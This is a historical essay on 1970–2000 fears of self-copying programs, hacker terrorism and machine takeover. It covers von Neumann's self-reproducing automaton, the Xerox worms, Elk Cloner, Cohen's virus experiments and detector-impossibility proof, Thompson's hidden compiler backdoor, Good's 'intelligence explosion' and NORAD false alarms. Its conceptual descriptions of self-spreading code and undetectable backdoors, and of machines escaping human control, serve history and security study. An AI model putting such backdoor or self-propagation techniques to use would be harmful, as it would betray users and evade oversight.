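# Fears of Self-Replicating Programs, Hacker Terrorism and Robot Extermination in Late-Twentieth-Century Computer Science

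## Three fears and where they came from

Between about 1970 and 2000, some computer scientists, officials, journalists and novelists came to believe that software might one day do harm on the scale of nuclear weapons. Some feared programs that copy themselves from machine to machine until nobody can stop them. Some feared that a few hackers, as people who break into computers were by then usually called, could cripple a country as terrorists. Others feared that robots, or intelligent machines of any shape, would replace humanity or kill it off.

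People often voiced these fears together. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned of self-copying machines and robots together in 2000. But each fear depends on different facts, so one can be right even if another is wrong. A self-copying program becomes a catastrophe only if many connected machines will run it, if it spreads faster than people can remove it, and if those machines do work that a society cannot go without for even a few days. Terrorism by computer needs an attacker who can reach the controls of something vital from outside, who wants to kill or terrify, and who expects a computer attack to do this better than a bomb. A robot takeover needs machines that match people at the work that power depends on, that can maintain and replace themselves without human help, and that people can neither redirect nor switch off.

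By 1970 mathematicians had settled one item on that list. A machine can, in principle, make a complete copy of itself.

### Viruses, worms and Trojan horses

A program is a list of instructions that a computer holds in its memory and carries out. The instructions are stored as numbers, like any other data, so a program can read, change or copy another program, or itself. A network is a group of computers that exchange data over wires or radio.

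A self-replicating program makes copies of itself that can make further copies. A computer virus is code that copies itself into other programs and runs when they run. Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist, formally defined it in the 1980s. A worm is a self-contained program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. In *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, a memo on a worm that had disrupted American computers the year before, Reynolds (1989) explained that a worm, unlike a virus, runs without a host program. The press had called that worm a virus, repeating an early guess by some computer people who had not yet taken a specimen apart. Reynolds wrote that some computer scientists were still arguing about the word a year later.

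A Trojan horse is a program that appears to do one thing and secretly does another. It does not have to copy itself, since users install it willingly, but some Trojan horses do. In December 1987 an electronic Christmas card drew a tree on the screen and also mailed itself to everyone on the recipient's address lists, which brought down IBM's worldwide network.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

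John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb, lectured on the theory at the University of Illinois in December 1949, well before any of this. He started from two statements that each seem obvious but cannot both be true. The first is that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, because it must hold a full description of the product and the rules for building it, so each generation of manufacture should be simpler than the last. The second is that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long evolution, more complicated ones.

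To resolve this, von Neumann, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, imagined a machine afloat among an unlimited supply of loose parts. A dozen or so kinds would do: switches, rigid bars, "muscles" that contract, devices that join and cut. Any machine X built from such parts has a coded description, φ(X), in the form of a long chain. The self-reproducing machine then has these components:

- A, the constructor, reads φ(X) and builds X from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
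- B, the copier, takes in any description and turns out two copies of it.
- C, the controller, switches on B and then A, ties the new machine to the spare description, and cuts the pair loose.

None of the three can reproduce. But X can be any machine, so let X be A + B + C. Give the assembly its own description and it builds another assembly with a description attached:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

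A machine that carries a plan of itself seems to need a plan of that plan inside it, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this with a description that covers only A, B and C and is used twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later survey, identifies this double use as the key to avoiding the paradox. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they translate into proteins and also copy when they divide.

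Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, worked out how the number of descriptions affects reproduction. If the copier leaves only two, the constructor uses up one and the offspring leaves with the other, so the parent can no longer reproduce and there is never more than one fertile machine. With a third description, parent and offspring are both fertile, and the population can double every round.

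If the machine's description also includes a device D that isn't needed for replication, each offspring comes with a D attached. Von Neumann used this to explain mutation. A random change to the part of the description that covers A, B or C usually leaves the next generation sterile, but a change to D is passed on to later generations. In a computer virus, D corresponds to the payload, the part that deletes files or prints a joke.

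According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann hoped that evolving automata would become complex enough to solve hard scientific problems. He said that machines below a "critical size" make only simpler machines, while above it the process "can become explosive". These terms don't amount to a warning, but they are striking from a man who had worked on the atomic bomb. He applied them to self-copying machines twenty years before anyone worried about such machines in practice.

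His physical machine has serious gaps, because he left out fuel, energy and any means of repair. His later version on paper, a pattern on a grid of squares, needed about 200,000 squares for one machine and its description. Nobody ran it on a computer until 1995, and then only in simplified form.

Software avoids most of these difficulties because its raw material is memory and its power comes from the building's supply. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, ran self-copying numbers on the computer of von Neumann's group at Princeton. He worked at night, when the machine was not needed for defence calculations. Under his simplest rule, a number n copied itself n squares along a strip, and collisions between numbers produced mutations. When he changed the rule so that numbers could reproduce only with a neighbour's help, cooperating clusters appeared, and *From Idea to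 Reality* lists parasitism among the behaviours he observed in them. Copying and parasitism in software are therefore older than computer networks, although Barricelli's numbers could not leave the experiment.

### Why copying frightens people more than failure

If a program on a network of a million identical computers copies itself once a minute, and every copy does the same, there are 1,024 copies after ten minutes, on about 0.1 per cent of the machines. An operator who notices then might reasonably think the trouble minor. After nineteen minutes the program is on half the network, and after twenty it is on all of it, whereas an ordinary fault that ruined one machine a minute would have ruined twenty.

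Real spread is slower, since copies increasingly land on machines that already have one, and it may never take off. If each copy produces an average of 0.9 new copies before somebody deletes it, one release leads to about ten copies in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the line dies out. If the average is 1.1, each generation is larger than the last, and the fiftieth is more than a hundred times the size of the first. The damage therefore depends heavily on whether the average is above or below one. Nobody can work out that average from the program alone, because it also depends on how many machines are alike, how well they are connected, and how fast their owners react.

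A nuclear explosion follows the same arithmetic. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and the reaction grows if on average more than one of these neutrons splits another nucleus. About eighty doublings, which take roughly a millionth of a second, are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. The comparison between a worm and a chain reaction is therefore mathematically right, but it doesn't show how much harm each step does, and an extra copy of a program may only waste some memory.

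### How "hacker" changed its meaning

By the 1980s the public called the people who wrote and released such programs hackers. The word came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In April 1955 its model railroad club asked anyone "working or hacking on the electrical system" to turn the power off first, according to minutes quoted in the MIT Alumni Association's *Happy 60th Birthday to the Word “Hack”* (2015). Among programmers, "hacker" came to mean someone skilled and playful. The Jargon File, a glossary that computer enthusiasts began in 1975, has eight definitions of the word. ITPro's *The history of hacking* quotes one about a person who enjoys exploring the details of programmable systems.

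The word was already being used for troublemakers at MIT in 1963, so the usual story that journalists then spoiled an innocent word is too simple. On 20 November that year MIT's student newspaper reported that the institute had cut back telephone services because of "so-called hackers". One of their methods was to connect a PDP-1 computer to the telephone system and have it search for an outside line. The passage resurfaced in *Tech (1882), Techie (1963)* (2005), a posting to a linguists' mailing list. Shapiro, in *Antedating of "Hacking" and "Hack"*, points out that this is unauthorised access by computer some two decades before the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first examples of that sense, from 1982 and 1983. He once thought that it also disproved the word's benign origin, but abandoned that view when a harmless use turned up in the railroad club's dictionary of 1959. He still recalls,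 in the Yale Alumni Magazine, that the malicious sense was widespread at MIT in the early 1970s.

Hacking involved both skill and trespass almost from the start. The victims in 1963 lost some telephone lines, but nobody at MIT thought of the culprits as terrorists. In the early 1980s, newspapers and legislators began using "hacker" to mean someone who breaks into computers, and that became the word's main public meaning.

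### Machines as successors

The fear of replacement is older than the computer. In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler sent a New Zealand newspaper a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the name Cellarius. He wrote that machines were evolving far faster than animals or plants, and that people were creating their own successors. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and might be quite comfortable. Butler acknowledged that machines could not yet take over, because they still needed people to feed them, mend them and make more of them. He ended by demanding, apparently with a good deal of mischief, that every machine be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

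Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the idea from Butler through George Eliot and E. M. Forster to American pulp magazines and Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), in which self-manufacturing killer robots built for a war develop beyond their original purpose. Takeover by intelligent machines is the most prominent theme they find, and most of the writers treated it as inevitable. In their reading, only one seriously considered whether people could control the robots' reproduction.

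The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, forced labour, in his play *R.U.R.*, which opened at the National Theatre in Prague in January 1921. His robots are chemical creatures, not metal ones, and are made in a factory. According to Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, the machine-made slaughter of the First World War had appalled Čapek. The plot supports this. In the English version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, universities petition for limits on production, shareholders refuse, and governments demand more robots for their armies. The robots then issue an order to kill all mankind, spare the factories and go back to work. The managers believe they have an advantage because they hold the only manuscript that explains how to make robots, but a member of their own household has just burned it. In hindsight, the struggle over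 a single secret formula looks rather like the later struggle over the secret of the atomic bomb.

With the arrival of computers, the argument shifted from machines' bodies to their minds. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing remarked that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Irving John Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better one. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he named two possible outcomes, Utopia and the extermination of the human race.

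Good's fuller version dates from 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers sometimes dropped that proviso. Good was not predicting doom, and the opening sentence of Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, ties human survival to building such a machine early.

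The argument is valid as far as "a better one", but an explosion requires a further premise about the size of the improvements. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total gain stays within a fixed limit (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never passes 2). If the improvements stay the same size or grow, the total has no limit. Definitions don't establish which case holds, and in the 1980s and 1990s forecasters such as the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to settle the question by extrapolating the growth of computing power.

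### The example of the atomic scientists

Butler and Čapek had already provided the images. The development of nuclear weapons added a real example of scientists building something that could destroy civilisation, along with a model for how such scientists should behave afterwards.

Scientists' warnings about nuclear weapons began before the first bomb fell on Japan. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, under the physicist James Franck, urged the American government to demonstrate the weapon before using it on Japan, and predicted an arms race if it did not. The government bombed Japan without a demonstration. That December, Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose cover from 1947 carried a clock set at a few minutes to midnight. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto asking scientists to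 meet and assess the danger of hydrogen bombs. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash. They came from both sides of the Cold War and attended as individuals, which let them discuss test bans and inspection in ways that diplomats could not. The Pugwash meetings continued and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Governments then signed a partial test ban in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and limits on American and Soviet missiles in 1972. It is hard to say how much of this the scientists caused, since governments had their own reasons to sign. Later engineers still saw the sequence as a method in which experts see the danger first, warn the public, talk across borders and help write the rules. Biologists tried part of this method in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for engineered bacteria, which, unlike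 bombs, can multiply.

The method depended on the fact that bomb material is scarce, the plants that make it are large, and missile silos can be counted from satellite images. One person can write a program, store it on a tape or disk, and copy it for almost nothing, so an inspector would have very little to count.

The vocabulary was easier to transfer than the method. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The last clause doesn't restrict what the weapon is made of, how big it is or who holds it, so a computer program could qualify if it could kill on the same scale.

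## 1970 to 1984: self-replicating programs in fiction and in the laboratory

The first programs to move between computers did so on the Arpanet, the American research network from which the Internet grew. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote one called Creeper. It started printing a file, stopped, found another computer with the same operating system, sent itself and its files there, and continued. It also printed the message "I'm the creeper: catch me if you can." Creeper left each machine when it moved to the next, so only one copy existed at a time. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself, and a second program, Reaper, that searched the network for Creepers and logged them out. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) lists Creeper and Reaper in a short history of early network experiments.

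Creeper posed little danger, since at most 28 computers on the network could run it and their operators were taking part in the project. Tomlinson later recalled no unintended effects. Yet by 1984 programmers were telling a more alarming story, in which Creeper had multiplied until it crowded out useful work at a laboratory and somebody wrote Reaper to stop it. A. K. Dewdney, a columnist at *Scientific American*, retold the story that May and admitted that he had believed it, perhaps because he wanted to. In a passage that Coding Horror's *Core War* reproduces, he concluded that rumour had merged an old game at Bell Laboratories with a later program at Xerox. He was mistaken, since Shoch and Hupp had described the real Creeper and Reaper two years before.

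Novelists were imagining more harmful programs at about the same time. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) summarises a subplot of David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), in which an unethical scientist writes a program named VIRUS. An infected computer dials random telephone numbers until another computer answers, then breaks into it and leaves a copy. VIRUS then slows the machine until it can do nothing except infect others. The scientist plans to sell a cure named VACCINE, but noise on a telephone line alters one copy of VIRUS, and VACCINE no longer works on it. In von Neumann's terms, the noise changed a part of the description that VIRUS did not need to copy itself, so its descendants inherited the change.

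Spafford knew of no earlier published use of "virus" for something that infects a computer. *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)* (Kopriva, 2024) dates the first recorded use slightly earlier, to about 1970. The computer scientist Leonard Adleman, who often gets credit for the term, has acknowledged that the science fiction writer Gregory Benford used it years before he did.

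### Brunner's tapeworm and the Xerox worms

"Worm" also came from a novel. In John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), a fugitive programmer releases a "tapeworm" into the data network that the United States depends on, to make the government's secrets public. The tapeworm grows as it travels. If somebody disables one segment, the program rebuilds itself from a counterpart at another station. One character protests that nobody can kill it short of "demolishing the net". Copying protects the tapeworm only because the country cannot do without the machines and so cannot switch them off.

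John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California, which had more than a hundred Alto computers on a local network. At night, most of them only tested their own memory. Cox (2008) notes in *Worms and Distributed Computations* that an Alto had room for only one program at a time, so an idle machine was completely free. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use the building as one computer with a hundred processors. They imagined a program that would spread through the building at night and withdraw to one or two machines in the morning, and had once compared the idea to the science fiction film *The Blob*. When they began to experiment, a colleague pointed out Brunner's novel, and they took the name "worm" from it. They opened their paper with a quotation from the novel, although they thought its all-powerful tapeworm was well beyond the technology of the day.

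Each Xerox worm consisted of segments, one per machine, and every segment stored the number of machines that the whole worm should occupy. A segment queried computers one at a time until it found a free one, then instructed it to restart over the network and supplied a copy of itself as the program to load. The segments sent each other regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost, and one of them searched for a replacement. This was meant to keep the worm at a constant size. Segments could not take over busy machines, and users could reclaim their computers by restarting them.

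The worms did real work. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another made wake-up calls by telephone and kept the list of calls on several machines so that none would be lost if one machine broke down. A third divided the work of drawing animations among machines. The most practical one loaded a test program into as many as 120 machines, which then exchanged messages in pairs to find faulty network connections, a very tedious job to do by hand.

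Early on, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and came back to find that dozens of computers had crashed. When they restarted one, it briefly ran its memory test, the worm loaded onto it, and it crashed again. They suspected that a copy of the worm had been corrupted on its way between machines and crashed every computer on which it started. Because crashed computers sent no reports, the worm never reached its proper size and kept spreading to more machines. Some segments were still running, but nobody knew where, and some of the machines were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp wrote that one began to imagine workers running around the building after the worm, as in Brunner's novel.

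The researchers had built an emergency stop into every worm because of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern". They sent a special message into the network and all the worms halted, but about a hundred dead machines remained around the building. The damage went no further because they had deliberately given the worms no code for writing to a user's disk. Afterwards they added a "worm watcher", which monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a limit. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

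This was the first well-documented case of a self-replicating program doing something its authors had not intended, and they stopped it with one message. That worked only because they had built a stop command into every copy before release and could reach every machine on the network. An attacker would be unlikely to include such a command. Shoch and Hupp also found that an ordinary fault could make a worm grow. If someone unplugged the link in the middle of a cable, each half of a two-part worm treated the other as failed and replaced it, so there were two worms when the link was restored.

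### Elk Cloner

In 1982 Rich Skrenta, a high-school student, released a virus called Elk Cloner on the Apple II, a home computer that loaded its programs from floppy disks. He had begun experimenting with such programs as practical jokes on classmates. Levy and Crandall analyzed the virus in *The Program with a Personality* (2020) and confirmed how it spread. When someone started the computer from an infected disk, Elk Cloner stayed in memory and attached itself to the commands that list a disk's files and load programs. If the next user inserted another disk without restarting the machine, the first of these commands they ran copied the virus onto it. Elk Cloner marked each disk in an unused spot to avoid infecting it twice. Skrenta gave each batch he released a serial number so that he could tell where an infection had started.

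The virus counted how many times a disk had started the computer. From the tenth start on, it ran a different trick every fifth start, such as making the text flash or the speaker click. At the fiftieth start, pressing the reset keys brought up a poem about the virus. Most of the tricks looked like passing faults and disappeared at the next restart. When Skrenta's mathematics teacher found the virus on one of his own disks, he accused Skrenta of breaking into his office, which was the only explanation that made sense at the time.

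Elk Cloner was the first virus to circulate among personal computers, though Spafford heard that a student at Texas A&M University had also written a virus in early 1982. Hardly anyone outside Skrenta's circle noticed Elk Cloner. Levy and Crandall searched 9,368 surviving Apple II disk images, 2,422 of which could have carried the virus, and found no infections. They suggest that it spread too slowly, was too well hidden and did too little harm to attract attention. It could spread only as fast as people carried disks between computers, and a user who restarted the machine for each new disk never caught it. People also had nothing to compare it with, and the press did not mention it until 1985.

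### Cohen's experiments

Security experts were alarmed by a virus that never left a handful of supervised machines, though almost nobody worried about one that did spread among unsuspecting people. On 3 November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, came up with a new kind of attack for a weekly computer security seminar taught by Adleman, who suggested calling it a virus.

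Under Cohen's definition, a virus inserts an exact or "evolved" copy of itself into another program. When a user runs an infected program, the virus runs first, with all of that user's permissions. It infects another program that the user is allowed to change, checks whether it is time to do damage, and then lets the original program run as usual. If a second user runs one of the first user's infected programs, the virus gains the second user's permissions as well. A virus can therefore spread without exploiting a flaw in the system, and can reach anyone connected to its starting point by a chain of people who share programs.

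The definition does not require a virus to do harm. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, describes one that would ask permission, compress a user's programs to save disk space, and unpack them when needed. He also accepts that a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. The definition is technically consistent, but a perfect virus detector would flag some useful programs and let through some very destructive ones that never copy themselves.

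Cohen (1984) reports in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* that he wrote the first virus in eight hours on a multi-user VAX computer running the Unix operating system. According to Adleman (2024), in *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, the whole department shared this computer because few people at the university had their own. Adleman thought it obvious that the virus would work, but Cohen persisted until he agreed to the test. When Adleman asked the department's chairman for permission, the chairman answered, "Sure, why not?"

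Cohen hid the virus at the start of a new program, vd, which drew diagrams of a user's files, and announced vd on the system's bulletin board. Since vd was new, nobody knew how fast it ought to run. Each infection took less than half a second, and nobody noticed the delay. As precautions, Cohen triggered every infection by hand, kept a record of each one, encrypted the dangerous parts of the code, and let the virus report its progress but damage nothing. In each of five trials, the virus gave him full rights over the system within an hour, with an average time of under thirty minutes and a shortest time of under five. Some people who knew about the attack were infected anyway.

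Five trials on one university computer whose users trusted one another, with the attacker supervising, are weak evidence about computers in general. But Cohen later found out why the attack had been so fast. In August 1984 he got permission to record who ran whose programs on a Unix system. A few "social" users accounted for most of the sharing, and administrators tended to try new programs as soon as somebody announced them. An administrator's account can change anything, so the virus needed to reach only one such account. The records also suggested that administrators could easily defend against this by using a separate, ordinary account for everyday work.

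After Cohen announced his results, the administrators in his own department banned all further security experiments, including a planned log that might have helped to trace viruses. Adleman recalls the chairman's second verdict as "Perhaps I was a bit hasty." Cohen then spent months asking to test viruses on three other types of system. He offered to let security staff watch everything, but one facility's security officer refused even to read the proposals. Cohen attributed this to fear, and argued that a ban stops only the people who would obey it, not those who mean harm. He had a point, but the administrators' caution was understandable, because they were responsible for a machine that held everybody's work and a student had just taken control of it in five minutes.

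One company did let Cohen continue, on a Univac 1108 whose operating system followed the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of rules written for military secrets. Under these rules, users cannot read files above their clearance or write to files below it, so secrets cannot leak downwards. But users with a high clearance may run programs from lower levels. In July 1984, after 18 hours on a type of computer he had never used, Cohen had a virus that spread from a low level to a higher one without breaking any rule. It could not have brought secrets back the same way, but it could have altered or destroyed the files it reached. A second set of rules, against reading from lower levels or writing to higher ones, would have blocked the virus, but with both sets in force the levels could exchange almost nothing.

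Cohen's summary of 1984 shows how little effort the viruses took:

| Virus for | Time to write | Time per infection | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix, the version in the five trials | 8 hours | 0.5 seconds | 200 lines |
| Univac 1108 | 18 hours | 20 seconds | 260 lines |
| Unix, in its command language | 15 minutes | 2 seconds | 7 lines |
| VMS, another operating system for the VAX | 30 minutes | 2 seconds | 9 lines |
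| Home computers and the IBM PC, in Basic | 4 hours | 10 seconds | 100 lines |

Only the first of these ran among ordinary users. Cohen was extrapolating when he warned that viruses would spread through networks as they did within one computer.

### Why no detector is always right

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus. A program that detects viruses is the obvious defence if people will not stop sharing programs.

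Suppose somebody offers a virus detector, D, that always gives an answer and is never wrong. An opponent can then write a program, C, that contains D and runs D on C's own text. If D classifies C as a virus, C infects nothing, so D has given a false alarm. If D classifies C as harmless, C infects another program, so D has missed a virus. Either way D is wrong, so the perfect detector cannot exist. Improving D to deal with C does not help, because the opponent can put the improved D inside a new C.

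A general theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene lets a program have access to its own code, as Kavvos (2017) explains in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*. C can therefore use its own full text, although it might seem unable to contain that text for the same reason that von Neumann's machine seemed unable to contain its own plan. A virus must be able to read its own code anyway to copy it.

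The proof is sound, but it rules out only a detector that never misses a virus, never gives a false alarm and always reaches a decision. The contradiction disappears if any one of these requirements is dropped. For example, a program that calls everything a virus will never miss one, though it is useless. Even C poses little problem for a cautious detector, because if D raises the alarm, C stays inactive and the user loses only one odd program.

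The proof also does not rule out recognising a virus already seen. Cohen's sample virus put the line 1234567 at the start of every file it infected, to avoid infecting the same file twice, so a checker could refuse to run any file that began with that line. An attacker could get around the checker by changing the line to 123456. Cohen concluded that a detector can be made for any given virus, but that no detector can catch every virus. He expected viruses and detectors to evolve against each other, as diseases and their hosts do. He also thought that a system could watch for unusual behaviour, such as one user's programs suddenly appearing in everybody's files, although a virus could avoid setting off the alarm by spreading slowly. Only complete isolation was certain to work, and it would remove most of what makes a shared computer useful.

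### From a game to germ warfare

In May 1984, some months before Cohen presented his results at two conferences, Dewdney's column introduced a game called Core War. Two players each write a program in a simple language, Redcode, and a referee program places both in a circular simulated memory of several thousand cells. The referee then runs one instruction from each program in turn. Swenson (1989) explained to hobbyists in *Core War* that a program wins by making its rival unable to continue, for instance by writing bad data into the middle of it. One of the simplest programs is a single instruction that repeatedly copies itself into the next cell and runs there, moving around the memory. The programs could not escape the simulation because no real computer of the time could run Redcode directly. Dewdney modelled the game on Darwin, which programmers at Bell Laboratories played in 1961.

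Readers wrote to Dewdney about hostile programs they had met outside the game Core War, and Elk Cloner first appeared in print in his follow-up *Computer Recreations* column of March 1985 (Dewdney, 1985). The column also described the plot of *Softwar*, a French thriller in which a hidden program waits for the American weather service to report a certain temperature in the Virgin Islands, then destroys all the software it can find on a Soviet network. Dewdney was tempted to say that if there had to be a war, it had better be a soft one, but he worried about how closely military software was tied to the control of weapons.

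Cohen's term reached the press by accident. Lee Dembart, a science reporter at the *Los Angeles Times*, asked Adleman at a conference what he was working on. Adleman replied that it was nothing much, but mentioned that a student of his was studying something they called computer viruses. He writes that saying those words to a reporter "is like saying 'walk' to a dog". *Discover* published Dembart's article in November 1984.

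In *Security Article Extracts*, a reprint that circulated among computer users, Dembart begins with germ warfare, which he calls so abhorrent that nations have outlawed it by treaty. He then says that computer scientists face something akin to it, and imagines sudden shutdowns of air traffic control, banks and factories. He doesn't use the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", but the United Nations had classed biological weapons as such since 1948. One of the first popular articles on computer viruses thus made the comparison implicitly, years before officials took it up. The word "virus" made the comparison much easier than "worm" would have.

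Cohen had encouraged this by comparing a virus with a delayed trigger to a disease that infects everyone, shows no symptoms, and after a week kills all its victims at the same moment, leaving perhaps a few remote villages. He predicted a much milder outcome for computers, in which most would stop for a significant period, with havoc in government, finance, business and universities. He offered no argument that people would die. Jerry Lobel, who managed computer security at the manufacturer Honeywell, came closer when he told Dembart that a virus in an air traffic control system or a hospital's patient monitors would be a disaster, but nobody in the article shows that a virus could get into either.

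Lobel also thought that no responsible expert should discuss viruses in public. He said a halfway decent programmer could work out the method in half a day, and if enough people heard of it, one would be crazy enough to try. Cohen answered that if he could think of it, so could somebody vicious, and it was better for a friendly researcher to think of it first. Physicists had much the same argument over fission in 1939. Secrecy about viruses would have protected little, since Skrenta had worked out the method at school two years earlier.

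Dembart's article also links Brunner, the Xerox worm, Core War and Cohen in a single line of descent, and says such earlier efforts inspired Cohen. Cohen cited the worm and Core War but insisted that neither was a virus, because neither infects other programs.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American government communications, took Cohen seriously. Around 1985, one of its analysts, whose name the agency has blacked out, described the danger in *Computer Virus Infections*, an article for a classified in-house journal. The analyst compared an ordinary Trojan horse to a single traitor in an army, and a virus to a disease that turns soldiers into enemy soldiers and may lose the war. The article cites Cohen's takeover times as evidence that the threat was real and calls on the agency's computer researchers to work on the problem. The analyst nevertheless warned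 against knee-jerk reactions, wanted the agency to weigh the cost of each measure against the risk, and aimed to make attacks expensive rather than impossible.

Most of the press was slower to take an interest. Rob Rosenberger, a computer consultant who collected virus myths, recalled in Scientific American's *When and how did the metaphor of the computer 'virus' arise?* that the media seldom mentioned viruses in the mid-1980s and treated them as an obscure theoretical problem. That changed only in late 1988, when a worm disrupted the Internet.

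### Thompson's compiler

Cohen's defences all depend on an honest expert being able to examine a program and see what it does. In his lecture accepting the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, Ken Thompson, one of the two creators of Unix, had already explained why such an examination may fail. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) dates the lecture to October 1983, a few weeks before Cohen's seminar. The text was published the following August as Thompson (1984), *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

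Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into binary code, which the machine runs and people can hardly read. The C compiler is itself written in C, so the old compiler has to translate each new one. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it inserted a back door, an extra password that would let him into any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a new version of itself. He compiled this version once, installed the binary, and deleted the alterations from the source. From then on, a programmer could read all the source code of the compiler and the login program, find nothing wrong, rebuild both, and still get the back door.

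The second alteration is a self-reproducing program, the kind Thompson and his friends wrote for fun in college. He pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of "excess baggage" and reproduce it too. Here the baggage is the login back door, which has the same role as the extra device D in von Neumann's machine.

Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not totally create themselves, however much they check the source, so people have to decide whether to trust the programmers. He didn't claim to have invented the attack, which he had read about in an Air Force study of an older system. Cohen, who counted the altered compiler as a limited form of virus, thought somebody could defeat it by writing a new compiler and login program so different from the old ones that the hidden code would not detect them, and then rebuilding everything with those. Thompson's conclusion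 is therefore a little too strong, although this method takes a lot of work and helps only someone who already suspects a problem.

After explaining how to put an invisible back door into Unix, Thompson criticised the press for its treatment of young intruders. He named the 414 gang, teenagers from Milwaukee who had broken into a number of large computers, and the Dalton gang from New York. He said their acts were vandalism at best and probably trespass and theft at worst, yet newspapers, television and films made heroes of them by calling them whiz kids. He thought misusing a computer was no more amazing than driving drunk, and he wanted breaking into one to carry the same stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house, even if the neighbour had left the door unlocked.

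He was partly concerned for the teenagers. He had watched some of them testify before Congress and thought they were completely unaware of how serious theft was. Most large companies were very vulnerable to intruders, and these companies were pressing legislators for new criminal laws. He warned that the acts the press admired would soon bring these teenagers years in prison.

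## 1979 to 1987: computers, hackers and accidental nuclear war

In 1980, three years before Cohen wrote his first virus, American bomber crews twice started their engines for a nuclear war because a computer part was failing. Nobody had attacked the computers, which belonged to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

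### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* how the system was supposed to work. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then looked for the rocket itself, so an error in one kind of sensor should not appear in the other. NORAD's computers analysed the readings and sent the results to the Pentagon, to a backup command post in Maryland, and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

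When a reading looked odd, officers at the four command posts conferred. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four times they moved to a second level, which brought in senior commanders, but they never reached the third, which would have brought in the president.

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers had mistakenly reported that somebody loaded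 the wrong tape.

A faulty chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June the chip, which was in the equipment that assembled the messages, began changing some of the zeros to twos at random. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where officers saw nothing because they had no display of the outgoing messages. SAC's duty controller ordered the crews to their aircraft. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon screens at the Pentagon showed missiles too. In the Pacific another airborne command post took off.

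Within minutes the officers decided that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected no launches, the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and each command post's screens showed a different attack. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

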